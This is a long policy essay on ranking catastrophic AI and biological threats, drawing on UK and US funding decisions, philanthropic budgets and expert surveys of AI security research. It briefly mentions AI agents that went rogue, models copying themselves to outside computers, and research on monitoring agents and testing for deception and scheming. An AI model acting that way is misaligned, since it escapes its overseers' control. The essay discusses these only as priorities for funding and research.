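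The wording of a request can also affect whether work on a threat gets funded. One participant said that a health ministry that asks a finance ministry for "preparedness" will face pointed questions about what that means and what return it brings. The term has no standard definition. The health ministry would do better to describe a result, such as that £10 million would cut the time needed to notice a new outbreak from 30 days to 20. If cases double every five days, doctors would then discover the outbreak when it was a quarter of the size.

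Nathan and Hyams conclude that some neglect is almost accidental and that officials can correct it with better institutions and clearer terms. Neglect that comes from elections or military competition is harder to correct because powerful people benefit from the present arrangement. This seems right, and a practical first step for an official is to find out whether anyone has opposed action on a threat or whether it has never reached the agenda. Many participants were more hopeful about work outside government, such as professional standards and changes to what universities reward.

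### Britain's choices in October 2026

A government's spending can show its priorities better than its speeches. On 24 October 2026, Britain announced about £600 million for AI, including £415 million for security. The figures in the table come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Spending | What it buys | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab, £100 million | AI tools to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster | All four biological threats |
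| Surveillance and countermeasures, £65 million | Better monitoring, and vaccines or treatments for priority diseases | All four biological threats |
| AI Security Institute, £120 million extra | Tests of new AI models, research and technical standards | Loss of control and AI-assisted attacks |
| National Cyber Shield, £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence, including £25 million for British innovators | AI-enabled cyberattacks |
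| Vulnerability centre, £70 million | AI tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | AI-enabled cyberattacks |

Biological threats come first with £165 million, followed by cyberattacks with £130 million and the AI Security Institute with £120 million. This order depends on counting the lab and the surveillance money together. If they are counted separately, cyber defence comes first. The Treasury also gave no period for these sums, so £100 million over two years would look much the same in the announcement as £120 million over six.

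The October package also covers only new spending. Britain had already committed about £1 billion to health protection under its pandemic strategy and another £1 billion to Weybridge, so it still seems to spend far more on natural disease than on AI. The package is better evidence of where ministers saw gaps in existing budgets than of their overall priorities. New spending is the right comparison for an official with a new sum to allocate, provided the old budgets continue.

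The lab's first tasks will be early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). These make sense under uncertainty because both would help however an outbreak began, but they do much less to prevent one. The October package had no money specifically for screening DNA orders or inspecting laboratories, although the new buildings at Weybridge should make accidents there less likely.

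Cyber defence has the clearest record of results. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two government pilots had already helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. That figure doesn't show how many of these vulnerabilities attackers would have exploited, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the cyber threat the pilots removed.

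The cyber money also came at a convenient time. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies rushed to patch two serious software flaws that AI had helped to find (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports that a flaw in the programming language PHP left 32 British government services temporarily offline. The flaw probably did not cause the decision, since ministers could hardly have designed a £70 million centre in two days, but it made the spending easier to defend. The biosecurity lab money fits less well with the view that governments only react to disasters, because no one has yet carried out the AI-assisted biological attack that worries MI5.

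### Loss of control in Britain

The government gave loss of control no budget line of its own. On 12 October it said it would explore covering this threat through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It also promised to look at how organisations could report near misses. Officials began planning how to respond to AI agent incidents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually handle.

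According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services and not to AI companies. The criticism is fair because by the time a hospital reports an AI agent in its network, the agent has already left its developer's control, whereas a developer could report the same behaviour in testing.

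A small budget does not prove that ministers ranked this threat low, because a legal duty on developers would cost the state relatively little. But the House of Lords was already considering the bill in October. If Parliament passes it without such a duty, the next opportunity could be years away. Judged by the consequences of delay, amending the bill was probably more urgent than anything in the spending package.

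### Should AI companies support the lab?

OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to the AI Biosecurity Lab, twice the government's commitment. Their models are among those that might help an attacker. A critic could reasonably worry that the lab will hesitate to recommend restrictions on its largest supporters, or will choose AI tools for problems that ordinary surveillance would solve more cheaply. The companies also have close ties to government. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser.

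Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are offering credits and access to their models, not cash. Anthropic is also offering technical support. Giving credits and access instead of cash limits the companies' influence over salaries and buildings, but it ties the lab's work to their products. It also means that £200 million is a poor measure of what the lab gains. If the lab would otherwise have spent £30 million on AI models, the credits save it that amount, and any credits beyond that are worth only what the extra use achieves.

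The objection is weak for the lab's first tasks, because a company has no obvious reason to want outbreaks detected late. It would be much stronger if the lab began advising ministers on which AI models were too dangerous to release. Britain has given model testing to the AI Security Institute, a sensible separation that the government should keep. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government hopes to attract philanthropic money. The lab could reduce the conflict of interest further by publishing what the companies provide and budgeting for rival models.

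### The American approach

The United States is considering regulating AI companies more directly. Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI (the most capable models), according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

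| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for some harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

These powers would cover both loss of control and AI-assisted attacks, and they would apply directly to developers, which Britain's spending cannot do. One weakness is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the Act became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace the best human researchers before then.

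For now, the American system relies largely on cooperation. President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit their most capable models for safety inspections, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly asked for laws to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. The companies' support makes such a law easier to pass, but it is weak evidence that this threat should come first, because companies may prefer rules on misuse by others to rules on their own conduct.

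The United States also has a July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research, a subject more relevant to laboratory accidents than anything in Britain's October package. A government can attach safety conditions to its research grants quickly and at little cost, but these do not bind laboratories that use only private money. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded panel of former senior officials, has named AI a priority. Such a panel can draw attention to a threat that no department is clearly responsible for. But it does not have to cut anything to pay for its priorities, so a minister still has to decide what to cut to pay for work on AI.

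### Starting from the worst outcome

Governments that test AI models need to decide which of many possible dangers to test for. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, advises them to start from the worst outcomes, work out which capabilities could lead to those outcomes, and only then choose the tests.

Suppose the worst outcome is an epidemic that kills more than a million people. Specialists would list the capabilities that could make one more likely, such as enabling untrained people to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Testers would then measure that capability, if possible before the developer releases the model. The model's results on other biology tests should not change the ranking unless those tests measure a capability on the list.

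Evaluators can easily start from tests rather than outcomes, because written tests are cheap and already exist. The results show what a model knows but may not show whether it can help cause a catastrophe. The laboratory trial with novices measured something closer to what a planner needs to know than the written virology test did. Starting from outcomes also protects useful research, since a government has less reason to restrict capabilities that do not lead to mass harm.

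The method's main weakness is that specialists may fail to imagine how a disaster could happen. It is also harder to use for loss of control, where people disagree more about which capabilities are dangerous. An official could reduce both problems by reserving some of the testing budget to look for harmful behaviour that nobody has listed.

### The case for present harms

Some public bodies give more weight to harm that people already suffer. Narayan said the government's responsibility begins with "protecting people from new social harms", and put a ban on AI-made intimate images and a planned social media ban for under-16s before national security. The World Internet Conference treats harm already occurring as a sign of urgency. The funders of the £54 million disease programme stressed current losses, noting, for example, that about one in six confirmed bacterial infections worldwide resisted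 antibiotics in 2023.

There is a good case for acting on present harms first. Officials can measure them, identify the victims and see within a few years whether a policy has worked. Voters may also be unwilling to fund protection against hypothetical disasters if a government ignores the problems they already face. But a government that always started with present harms would never prepare for unprecedented disasters, which may account for the largest expected losses.

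Britain partly avoids having to rank threats by using different tools and institutions for them. It has addressed intimate images mainly through law, and it has told the AI Security Institute to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and some crimes, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. A ban on certain images competes little with a vaccine laboratory for money, but it does compete with a bill on AI developers for Parliament's time, so an official should compare the ban and the bill directly.

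### Questions to answer before seeing the minister

An official should be able to answer these questions before presenting a ranking:

1. What would the next £10 million buy for each of the top three threats, and how many deaths would it avert?
2. How many of those deaths would be at home, and does the order change if the minister counts everyone?
3. Which actions need a new law, and when is the last chance to amend one that Parliament is already considering?
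4. Who will enforce the law, and how many inspectors do they need?
5. What will each action have achieved by the end of the budget year, and what will remain if next year's money does not arrive?
6. Which threats did no department put forward?
7. Would the order have been the same a month before the latest incident?
8. Who supplied the evidence, and do they stand to gain money or avoid regulation?
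9. What would the government have to stop doing to pay for the first item?

The sixth question is easy to miss because officials usually build a national ranking from what departments send them, so a threat that no department is responsible for can be left out. One person outside those departments should compare the list with an independent one, such as RAND's six global threats, and ask about anything missing. If nobody is responsible for a missing threat, the minister should first name a lead department, which costs almost nothing and can happen the same day.

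## How a funder sets its order

A private foundation cannot pass laws or inspect laboratories, but it can add money to fields where governments, companies and other donors already spend. The order in which it acts on threats therefore depends on what its next grant would add to the work they will fund anyway.

### What would happen without the grant

In this invented example, a foundation can spend $5 million on either a vaccine trial that would prevent 500 deaths or laboratory safety training that would prevent 120. Without the foundation's money, there is a 90% chance that a government would pay for the trial and a 10% chance that someone else would pay for the training. A grant to the trial therefore prevents only 50 more deaths on average (10% of 500), while a grant to the training prevents 108 (90% of 120). The foundation should fund the training first, even if natural pandemics are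 by far the larger threat.

That result assumes the government would do nothing useful with the money it saved. If the government would spend that money on another trial that averts 200 deaths, the foundation's grant to the first trial averts a further 180 deaths (90% of 200), or 230 in total, and the first trial moves back to the top. So the foundation also has to ask what other funders would do with the money they save. A health department that must return unspent funds to the treasury probably won't use them to prevent another epidemic, whereas another biosecurity foundation probably would.

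More often, a funder rules out part of a field because others already fund it. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out the plans of the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Large companies can pay for their own cyber defences, so the foundation expects to spend significant money on defending organisations with fewer resources. AI companies already spend heavily on making their models safe, so the foundation wants to support independent evaluators and public research.

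### Coefficient Giving's two budgets

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety. Most of the money it spends comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The figures below come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026. "Fieldbuilding" means attracting and training people to work on a subject.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
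|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving cites two reasons for hurrying. It thinks AI may transform society within a few years, although most of its grants would, in its view, be worth making even if that took much longer. It also expects many new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it considers money today more useful than money in two years.

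Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect outbreaks, argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* in December 2025 that the groups he most wanted to support might soon have more money than they could use, which made earlier gifts more valuable. If a field gets $2 billion this year and $6 billion next year, and returns are logarithmic, a dollar given this year does three times as much good as one given next year.

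The argument applies only to fields that the new donors will choose, and only if the money arrives. KSL reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. The share price could fall before then, and a charity that had doubled its staff in anticipation might have to lay people off.

To move faster, Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute.

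Whether a funder should approve grants faster depends on how much harm a bad grant can do. Suppose one grant in 20 is bad, and a slower review would replace it with a good one but reduce every grant's benefit by 10%. If a good grant produces one unit of benefit and a bad one merely wastes its money, 20 quick grants produce 19 units and 20 slow ones produce 18. If the bad grant does five units of harm, the quick grants produce only 14. Fast approval therefore suits research grants better than campaigns to change a law, which can backfire.

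Even with these changes, Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff describe closing an open call for proposals so that they could look for people who could start projects the field lacks, which takes far more work per dollar.

A funder with more money than staff should rank grants partly by the good they do per hour of work. Suppose a $20 million grant takes 100 hours to investigate and averts 400 deaths, while a $500,000 grant takes 40 hours and averts 40. The small grant does four times as much good per dollar but a quarter as much per hour. A large funder will tend to choose the large grant and leave the small one to someone else. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that in September Coefficient Giving handed its career-change grants to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation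 that takes 12 days on average to decide on such grants.

### Is AI the more crowded field?

If the $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity in Coefficient Giving's 2026 figures were all the money in each field, AI would have about 6.7 times as much funding. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar would do equal good in both fields if AI's importance multiplied by its tractability were also 6.7 times that of biosecurity. Under the curve that Coefficient Giving used for GiveWell, where returns diminish more slowly, it would only have to be twice as high.

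Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, lists a dozen other AI safety funders. Its estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, including Coefficient Giving. That total counts some money twice, because funders give through one another, and leaves out direct spending by governments and AI companies.

Biosecurity gets a lot of outside money too, including Britain's £1 billion for health protection. If governments and others spent $2 billion a year on work that also protects against deliberate epidemics, biosecurity would have $2.15 billion and be slightly more crowded than AI on these figures. A funder interested only in epidemics that could end civilisation would exclude most of that spending and might find biosecurity less crowded than AI.

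Coefficient Giving's own figures are not quite comparable either. The AI sum is a forecast for the whole year, while the biosecurity sum stops in September. At the same pace, the biosecurity sum would reach at least $200 million by December, which would lower the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding to about five. Both sums also consist of commitments, some of which will pay for several years of work. A $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI, for example, covers three years.

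To correct the comparison, a funder would need to know how much governments, companies and donors spent on each problem in the same year, without double counting, and how much they plan to spend next. It would also need the totals broken down by type of work, because a well-funded field can still have large gaps. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, perhaps most activities that would make advanced AI go better have no significant project working on them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. One example is policy advice in important but neglected countries.

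### A ranking of biosecurity projects

Coefficient Giving's spring 2026 *Request for Proposals* in effect ranks biosecurity work in two tiers. The first covers protective equipment and clean air, safeguards on AI and biotechnology, policy and advocacy, and fieldbuilding. The funder was "much less likely" to support the second, which includes intelligence on attackers, detection by genetic sequencing, rapid diagnostic tests, germicidal ultraviolet light, food supplies, and medicines that work against many diseases.

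Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the biosecurity team, gives much of the reasoning in *The Four Pillars*. Preparing for a list of known diseases suits natural outbreaks, but an attacker can choose something not on the list. Any disease still has to enter the body, and the airways are the hardest route to protect. A reusable respirator that filters out 99% of particles typically costs less than $50 and works for six months without new filters. Snyder-Beattie thinks a stockpile of 30 million for essential workers in the United States could cost less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, below the essay's usual price of $20 to $80, so the plan depends on a large discount. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5.

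The essay also calls early detection "especially neglected and tractable", yet the request puts it in the second tier. The most likely explanation is that the team already funds a detection system at SecureBio, so another grant would add less.

A member of the same team has also published a list of ten projects that need someone to lead them. Five would help people get through a severe outbreak:

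- stockpiles of protective equipment in more countries;
- tested instructions for turning a bedroom into a clean room;
- tested instructions for making respirators from household materials;
- cheap sensors that show whether such protection is working;
- larger national food reserves.

Three others concern prevention: regular tests of the safeguards at AI companies and DNA suppliers, demonstrations for policymakers of what AI can do in biology, and laws against creating one especially dangerous class of synthetic organism. The remaining two are to raise public awareness and to recruit leaders for all the others.

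The list is not in order of priority, but its author explains why it includes these projects over others. The author expects physical protection to succeed more often than attempts to stop attackers, although successful prevention would be worth more. The author gives medicines lower priority because they take a long time to develop and drug companies already spend heavily on research. By the author's count, only about 160 people work full-time on biological threats to humanity's survival, and the scarcest resource is people with the judgment and commitment to run a project.

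Each project has a target and a date, so a funder can tell whether the project has failed. The target for the stockpiles is for at least three countries, with 500 million people between them, to hold enough equipment by the end of 2027 to protect all their critical workers for six months.

One reader objected that the list favours cheap projects over expensive ones that may matter more, such as building the capacity to make vaccines quickly. That preference makes sense for a private funder only if governments will pay for the expensive projects.

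The list also reflects its author's values. The author worries much more about deliberate epidemics than about natural ones or laboratory accidents, and most about those that could kill everyone. Home-made clean rooms would probably add little in another pandemic like COVID-19. A foundation that gave more weight to pandemics of that size would rank detection and vaccines higher.

### Funders with a different order

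The MacArthur Foundation, a large American grantmaker, has put outbreak detection first in at least one major award, giving $100 million to Sentinel, a project to detect and respond to infectious diseases, according to the foundation's *Sentinel Awarded $100 Million to Prevent Pandemics*. The foundation's president stressed that such diseases kill millions every year and that investment in global public health is at risk. The award makes detection slightly less neglected, which gives other funders a reason to look elsewhere.

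The OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience starts with four areas: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba says the foundation chose large, near-term risks where it could have an immediate effect. A funder concerned only with catastrophes would probably leave out the effects on young people.

The foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about what its list omits, such as laws that would slow the company down. Manifund reports that the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, include such restrictions, among them speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Coefficient Giving tries to keep its AI policy grants independent of any financial interest. When it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it gives the shares to a malaria charity by default.

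### Spreading money or concentrating it

How widely a funder should spread its money depends on how much it has to give. Suppose other donors give $50 million a year to field A and $200 million to field B. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic and that doubling B's money would do three times as much good as doubling A's. The next dollar then does more good in A, until A has received about $17 million more. A funder with less than that to give each year should give it all to A, while a larger one should split the remainder, with $1 going to A for every $3 to B.

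| Funder's budget | To field A | To field B |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| $20 million | $17.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $200 million | $62.5 million | $137.5 million |

The smallest funder should concentrate on A, while the largest should give most of its money to B. A foundation could therefore be wrong to divide its money in the same proportions as Coefficient Giving, even if it agreed with all of Coefficient Giving's estimates.

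Coefficient Giving has one team planning for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different arrival dates. A small foundation can leave the hedging to the rest of the field. Suppose it gives a 70% chance to early arrival, but 95% of the field's money already goes to projects that assume early arrival. If each kind of project is equally valuable when its assumption about timing is right, a dollar for projects that assume later arrival does about eight times as much good (0.3 ÷ 5 compared with 0.7 ÷ 95), even though the foundation expects AI to arrive early.

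### Relying on one funder

Manifund's estimates imply that Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the listed AI safety funding in 2025 and will provide about 54% in 2026. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars argues that such dependence is dangerous because one programme officer's decision can determine whether an organisation survives, and one funder's blind spots can become the whole field's. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. The FTX Foundation provided a relatively small part of the money in its fields, but its collapse still did great damage.

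More funders would also bring problems, since they may pay for the same thing twice or compete for the few experienced grantmakers. A harmful project needs only one funder's approval. If each funder independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one backs it is 5% with one funder, 23% with five and 54% with 15. But if each has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, the chance that all of them reject it falls from 40% with one funder to 1% with five.

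Lewars favours a handful of large funders who consult one another. This seems a reasonable balance, though Lewars runs an advisory business for donors and acknowledges the conflict of interest. Consulting one another helps funders stop harmful grants, but if they always defer to each other, they lose the benefit of separate judgments.

A second funder can also pay for projects that the first will not. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says the organization can typically point outside donors to options 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as its main donor's marginal grant in AI safety. A new funder should ask why the main donor has not already paid for these options. If the reason is political or reputational, the options may be excellent, but if the donor doubts that they will work, the estimate may be too high.

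Having many donors protects a field less if they all depend on the same companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that much of the expected new money will come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. If those shares fell sharply, funding for outside scrutiny of AI would shrink. A foundation whose wealth comes from elsewhere can be more useful by promising to keep funding that work if the shares fall.

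### Advice from people who want grants

Funders depend on specialists to tell them which projects are worthwhile, and many of those specialists run projects that need money. Redwood Research, which had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Coefficient Giving's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. An organisation that studies a danger usually has a better claim to funding when the danger looks serious, though this does not mean that Redwood exaggerated anything.

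Rejected applicants have interests too. The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder, which shows how hard it can be to find anyone in the field without a stake.

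A funder can ask each adviser to rank every project except their own, and to name what they would cut to fund their own. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. These methods can reduce favouritism between projects, but not researchers' shared belief in the importance of their field. Ten AI researchers who left out their own work could still all rank AI above pandemics, so a foundation choosing between the two needs advisers from both fields and at least one person who works in neither.

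## How researchers set their order

A foundation can move its money from pandemics to AI in a single meeting, but a scientist who has spent ten years on viruses would need much longer to become an expert on AI systems. Research is also slow. The AI research institute plans projects for one to three years, so a choice it makes in December 2026 may not produce a result until late 2029. Research mostly helps by showing governments, companies or other researchers what to do, and rarely removes a threat by itself, so its value depends on who is waiting to use the results.

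### The cost of changing subject

Changing fields hurts people's prospects even at the start of a career. According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), people who apply for a doctorate in a new discipline find it harder to get in. A reference from someone who publishes in the new field seems to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptionally influential work.

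In *Become a better you*, Yu (2021) found that among over 14,000 physicists, those who changed direction more tended to gain more in scientific impact, and published about as much as before. This is more encouraging than the previous finding, but the two are compatible, because a physicist who changes topic within physics keeps most of their training. Yu's result is also only a correlation, and physicists whose work was going well may have felt freer to try something new.

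A machine-learning researcher can move between topics in AI safety fairly easily, but needs a much better reason to move into vaccine research. Suppose retraining takes two years. Over a ten-year career, the new subject has to be 25% more valuable per year to break even. If the researcher expects AI to take over the work in three years, the new subject has to be three times as valuable per year.

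### One scientist or a whole institute

A scientist choosing a job should ask who would do the work otherwise. If the next candidate would achieve 80% as much, taking the job adds only a fifth of what the scientist will achieve there. The institute instead asks whether another institute would run the same project.

An institute can also take more risks than a single scientist can. Suppose a project has a one in ten chance of an important result. A scientist who spends three years on it will probably have little to show, which makes the next job harder to get. An institute that runs ten unrelated projects like this has a 65% chance of at least one success. It should be willing to choose such projects and protect the careers of staff whose projects fail. But an institute with 30 scientists would have only three people for each project.

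### Questions that hold up other work

Some research is valuable mainly because other projects cannot choose well without it. In a hypothetical example, four teams are each building a monitor for AI agents and must pick one of two designs. Each monitor would avert 60 deaths with the right design and none with the wrong one, but nobody knows which is right. If the teams guess, they avert 120 deaths in total on average.

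A fifth team could build another monitor, which would avert 30 more, or study which design works, which would raise the other teams' total to 240. The study is worth four times as much as the monitor, although it stops no attack or accident by itself. If only one team were waiting for the answer, the study and the monitor would be worth the same, and if every team had already committed to a design, the study would be worth nothing.

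The *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities*, a 2024 draft by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists open questions about safeguards without ranking them. One is who should have access to sensitive biological data for training AI. Another is whether restricting that data would reduce the risk of misuse at all. Researchers should answer the second question first, because if restrictions don't work, nobody needs to decide who is exempt from them.

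Someone also has to be ready to use the results. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* describes a process in which a policy institute identifies a goal, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, a technical organisation develops a workable solution, and companies adopt it. Its author thinks experienced people are the main shortage. A policy institute should therefore check that a technical group has the staff to take up its proposal before spending a year writing it.

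### A survey of 53 experts

Researchers who want outside advice on AI topics can start with a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers, many of them authors of important papers, to rate 105 technical topics in AI reliability and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them did so. Each chose areas they knew and said how far they agreed with two statements about each topic, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

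- *Importance*: solving the topic's central problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability*: about $10 million more over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. These topics scored highest, with the number of raters in brackets.

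| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as AI models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and a model's awareness of its situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
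| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The experts preferred practical testing to theory. Six of the top ten topics were about testing for dangerous capabilities, while the mathematics of how neural networks learn came last. The question partly explains this preference, since a team can build a test in two years but may need ten to develop a theory.

The score also doesn't estimate how much harm a project would prevent. Importance measures the value of solving the whole problem, but tractability measures only the likelihood of some progress. A topic where $10 million would certainly achieve a little can therefore outscore one where it might achieve a great deal. The score omits how much others already spend. Britain has since promised its AI Security Institute more money, so another testing team may add less than it would have in early 2025.

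### How much one rating matters

Only three people rated the importance of the top topic, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, the topic would have scored 19.83 and come third. The next table shows how far a topic could move if one rater changed one answer by a single point.

| Topic | Raters | Actual place | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities | 3–4 | 1st | 1st to 3rd |
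| Tests for help with weapons | 3 | 2nd | 1st to 5th |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4th | Joint 2nd to 4th |
| Finding hidden abilities that tests miss | 16 | 6th | 6th or 7th |

The last two topics were also among the five on which experts agreed most. An institute with no other information would do better to start with one of those two than with the topic that nominally ranked first.

O'Brien and colleagues left 29 topics out of the ranking because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. These included everything on privacy and fairness, and tests of whether AI can do AI research. The forecast that AI will replace the best researchers in 2027 is a strong reason to consider those tests, and their absence from the ranking doesn't indicate how valuable they are.

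Experts rated the fields they knew best, which were often their own. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own work. Of the 53 experts, 52 gave at least one topic 4 or more on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues took this as a sign of broad optimism, but people who have chosen to work on a topic would probably rate it highly anyway.

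Different people also rated different topics. If security engineers rate more harshly than people who study groups of AI agents, security will rank lower whatever its merits. An institute that surveys its own staff can reduce this problem by having everyone rate a few topics outside their field and comparing each rating with that person's average.

### Eight topics that need more than $10 million

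Experts rated eight topics as important but much less tractable at the scale they were asked about. Each topic's average importance rating was at least 4, and at least one point higher than its average tractability rating. Between three and eight people rated each topic.

| Topic | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to model weights | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply of hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
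| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Encrypting weights and protecting the keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Running models inside sealed-off hardware | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting tampered models or training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 |

Six of the eight are security engineering, which often needs specialists in hardware, software and machine learning to work together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting two to five years, and think governments are well placed to pay for them.

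A low tractability score means only that $10 million over two years would achieve little. A problem that $50 million over five years would certainly solve could still score 2. This matters for loss of control, because a model that can copy itself to outside computers is much harder to stop. A security engineer who wants to work on that problem could join a company or government laboratory with a large enough budget. The research institute probably can't solve it alone, but it could work out what a full programme would cost and which part should come first.

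### Two lists of security priorities

In July 2026 researchers from RAND, the AI security company Irregular and several other organisations published a second ranking, which did take effort and existing work into account. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew up a list of 68 possible projects, with help from five interviews and a workshop. The workshop's 14 participants rated the importance of each project, and seven other experts rated the effort it would take. Researchers then counted existing projects with the same aim, and combined the results:

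cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. The formula assumes that all the projects share the credit equally, so one rival project halves the new project's score. Gekker and colleagues could count only the work they could find, so some topics may look more neglected than they are if companies or governments are working on them in secret.

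The two resulting lists look very different, as these five projects show.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Running models inside sealed-off hardware | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Methods for auditing the security of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for expert test attacks | 18.00 | 1.27 |
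| Shared library of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The deterrence strategy ranked first for importance and the library first for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the most important projects tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research, while the most cost-effective are basic tools that the field still lacks. Sealed-off hardware is about five times as important as the library, but the formula implies that the product of its effort and existing projects is roughly 500 times the library's. The 2025 survey also found this kind of hardware important and hard to develop, which makes that judgment more believable.

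The library's first place is much less secure. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the rating guide. One top rating can therefore outweigh all the others. The library's published average and spread are possible only if 12 people rated it and exactly one gave it a 5. If that person had given it a 4, its importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness about 0.33, and it would have fallen outside the top ten.

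Auditing is a safer choice for the research institute, since it came eighth for importance and second for cost-effectiveness. This ranking calls for some caution because Irregular, whose staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, sells audits and test attacks. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The workshop participants, who set the importance scores, came from government and civil society as well as industry. Even so, an institute should consult a few security experts with nothing to sell before it commits several years to the subject.

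A small institute can reasonably start with the cost-effectiveness list, because it can finish some of the projects on it without anyone's permission. But once a good library exists, the institute may do better to spend its next year on something harder.

### What biologists should watch for

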